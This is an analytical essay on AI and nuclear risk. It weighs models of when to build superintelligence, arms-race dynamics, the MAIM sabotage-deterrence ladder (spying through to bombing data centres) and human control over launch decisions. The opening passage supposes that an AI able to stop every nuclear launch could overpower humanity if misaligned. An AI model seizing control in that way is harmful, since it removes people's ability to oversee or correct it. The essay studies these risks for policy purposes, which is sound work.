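An AI that only advised leaders or inspected missile sites would leave humans in control of the weapons, so it could remove only part of the nuclear danger. To remove all of it, an AI would have to be able to stop any nuclear state from launching, even against its will. An AI that powerful would probably also win a conflict with humanity, so the AI that could reduce nuclear risk the most would also do the most damage if it were misaligned.

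Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that catastrophe could also come long after the first AGI. People might misuse obedient systems, for example, or hand over more and more control until they could not take it back. If AI ended a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe but introduced a 1 percent yearly risk of an equally bad one, even a perfectly safe transition to AGI would not lower the yearly risk.

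### When it pays to wait

The simple calculation offers a choice between building the AI now and never building it. In Binder's model, developers can also wait while safety research makes the AI less dangerous. Suppose that research lowers the launch risk x by a fraction k each year. A year's delay then reduces the launch risk by about kx. It also exposes humanity to the yearly risk h, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so its cost is about h(1 − x). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost, which means as long as:

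x > h / (h + k)

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent. The best policy is to wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If nuclear extinction is the only other danger, at 0.001 percent a year, the launch risk should fall to about 0.01 percent first, which would take about 76 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. If the disaster were instead a war with a yearly risk of 1 percent, the launch risk would only need to fall to 9 percent, which would take about eight years from the same starting risk.

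Even 0.01 percent is lax by one historical standard. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

McAleese reaches a similar rule with different numbers. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Delaying superintelligence then reduces the total risk unless all other existential risks add up to more than about 1 percent a year. The existential risk from nuclear war alone is far below that, though the estimated yearly reduction of one percentage point is little more than a guess.

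A government may accept a higher risk than would be best for humanity. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, and cares mainly about its own survival, it should launch, according to the formula, once the risk is below 9 percent. Binder points out that better safety research could therefore increase the total danger. A technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 percent could lead this government to launch at once instead of waiting, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

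Bostrom defends much higher limits. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing and disease. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Nuclear war contributes very little to these numbers. Bostrom's baseline includes the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly of age and illness. An average of 40 remaining years means a yearly chance of death of about 2.5 percent. Suppose nuclear war accounts for 0.1 percentage points of this, as it would with a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. An AI that removed only that danger would raise life expectancy from 40 to about 42 years, and the limit would be 4 percent. Bostrom's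 paper argues for using AI to cure ageing, and it offers little support for the claim that humans are too dangerous to leave alone.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now, so his calculation leaves out all the future generations that human extinction would prevent. According to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and might never do it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the omission of future generations and to Bostrom's silence about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of death in exchange for a thousand-year life.

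Even in Bostrom's model, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because safety research would probably advance fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. A national security exemption would push the work into the military, and an international agreement could lead to cheating or to conflict over accusations of cheating.

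### How AI could first make nuclear war more likely

The calculations so far assume that nuclear risk stays the same until the AI arrives, but preparing for superintelligence could raise it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that even AI far below human level can make other disasters more likely, for instance by contributing to an arms race.

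A race to build AI could raise the risk of nuclear war enough to cancel the benefit of ending that risk afterwards. Ten years at a 2 percent yearly risk of nuclear war carry a total risk of 18 percent, the same as a hundred years at 0.2 percent. If the race raised the yearly risk from 0.2 to 2 percent for a decade, ending nuclear risk afterwards would not reduce the total risk over the century, even if the AI itself were perfectly safe. The race would weaken the case for AI less if humans were already more dangerous to themselves. With a baseline of 1 percent a year, the same decade would lower the break-even risk from AI only from 63 to 55 percent.

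Those years could be dangerous partly because nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles. In the 1950s many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Both were myths, but AI Frontiers notes that they contributed to the Cuban crisis. Leaders may also be less willing to tolerate being behind. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability if they believed whoever led in AI would win everything.

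AI could more directly threaten the weapons meant to survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it might find submarines in a "transparent ocean", locate mobile missile launchers or run a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. These advances could remove the protection that deterrence gave both sides in 1962. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. But a state that only feared losing its deterrent might still fire early in a crisis.

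AI can also give leaders less time to decide. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of a missile attack. According to AI Frontiers, AI-enabled guidance helps hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders may detect them only a few minutes before impact. Leaders in such a crisis would not have the six days that Kennedy had for secret debate.

Finally, a state might attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeded. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that both might think differently if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept missiles in Cuba, though the missiles would have changed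 the balance of power much less than a superintelligence could.

The likelihood of a race depends partly on what governments believe about winning one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But suppose racing has a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing. Racing alone then yields 2.8 on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each side now has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but it would still race if it expected its rival to.

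That trust may be achievable. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and argue that American companies and officials have largely created the story of a race. They warn that China could start racing if it believes the story.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stop such a race by threat. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. The possible attacks form a ladder:

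1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training of the AI.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because data centres are easy targets. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs ordinary consumer services.

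Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If the lower steps of the ladder fail, a state would have to bomb a nuclear power or give up.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state must strike first, at an unfinished project whose danger it can only estimate. The air strike on Cuba that Kennedy rejected in 1962 would have been a similar gamble.

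Mistaken blame would be another danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes an attack harder to detect. That unpredictability could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary software fault for a rival's attack. Secret sabotage might still delay a dangerous project at little cost, and the inspections would be useful even without the threat. But the upper steps of the ladder would add to the nuclear risk that AI is supposed to remove.

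### Who would decide to launch

AI Frontiers argues that no state will give an AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, although this is the most familiar fear. Political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little use for AI in this role, because their nuclear targets are mostly large, fixed and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved nuclear decisions.

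Official statements support this view. In *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Arms Control Association lists commitments to human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The list has no entry for North Korea or Israel. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the 2024 agreement on human control between Presidents Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit", since neither leader was likely to want anything else.

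A state might still automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and Rendall and colleagues treat this as a precedent. They think automation could appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Russia as a possible candidate. A state might also automate because it feared a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, a motive that AI Frontiers' argument about vanity overlooks.

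Full delegation nevertheless seems less likely than a gradual loss of human judgement. The official commitments do not define how much AI may do before a person decides, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human control". The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient." In the 2026 incident with the Chinese ship, people were in charge throughout but still nearly boarded it because of an AI's mistake.

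AI could also improve human decisions. SIPRI expects it to improve warning of attacks, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that it could make nuclear weapons safer to operate, as long as people still make the critical decisions. Much depends on how warning systems use it. In 1979, 1980 and 1995, independent sensors exposed false alarms. An AI that checked each sensor separately could add another such safeguard, but one that merged all the sensors into a single high-confidence report could remove the existing ones, because an officer in Petrov's position would see only the conclusion, with nothing to check it against.
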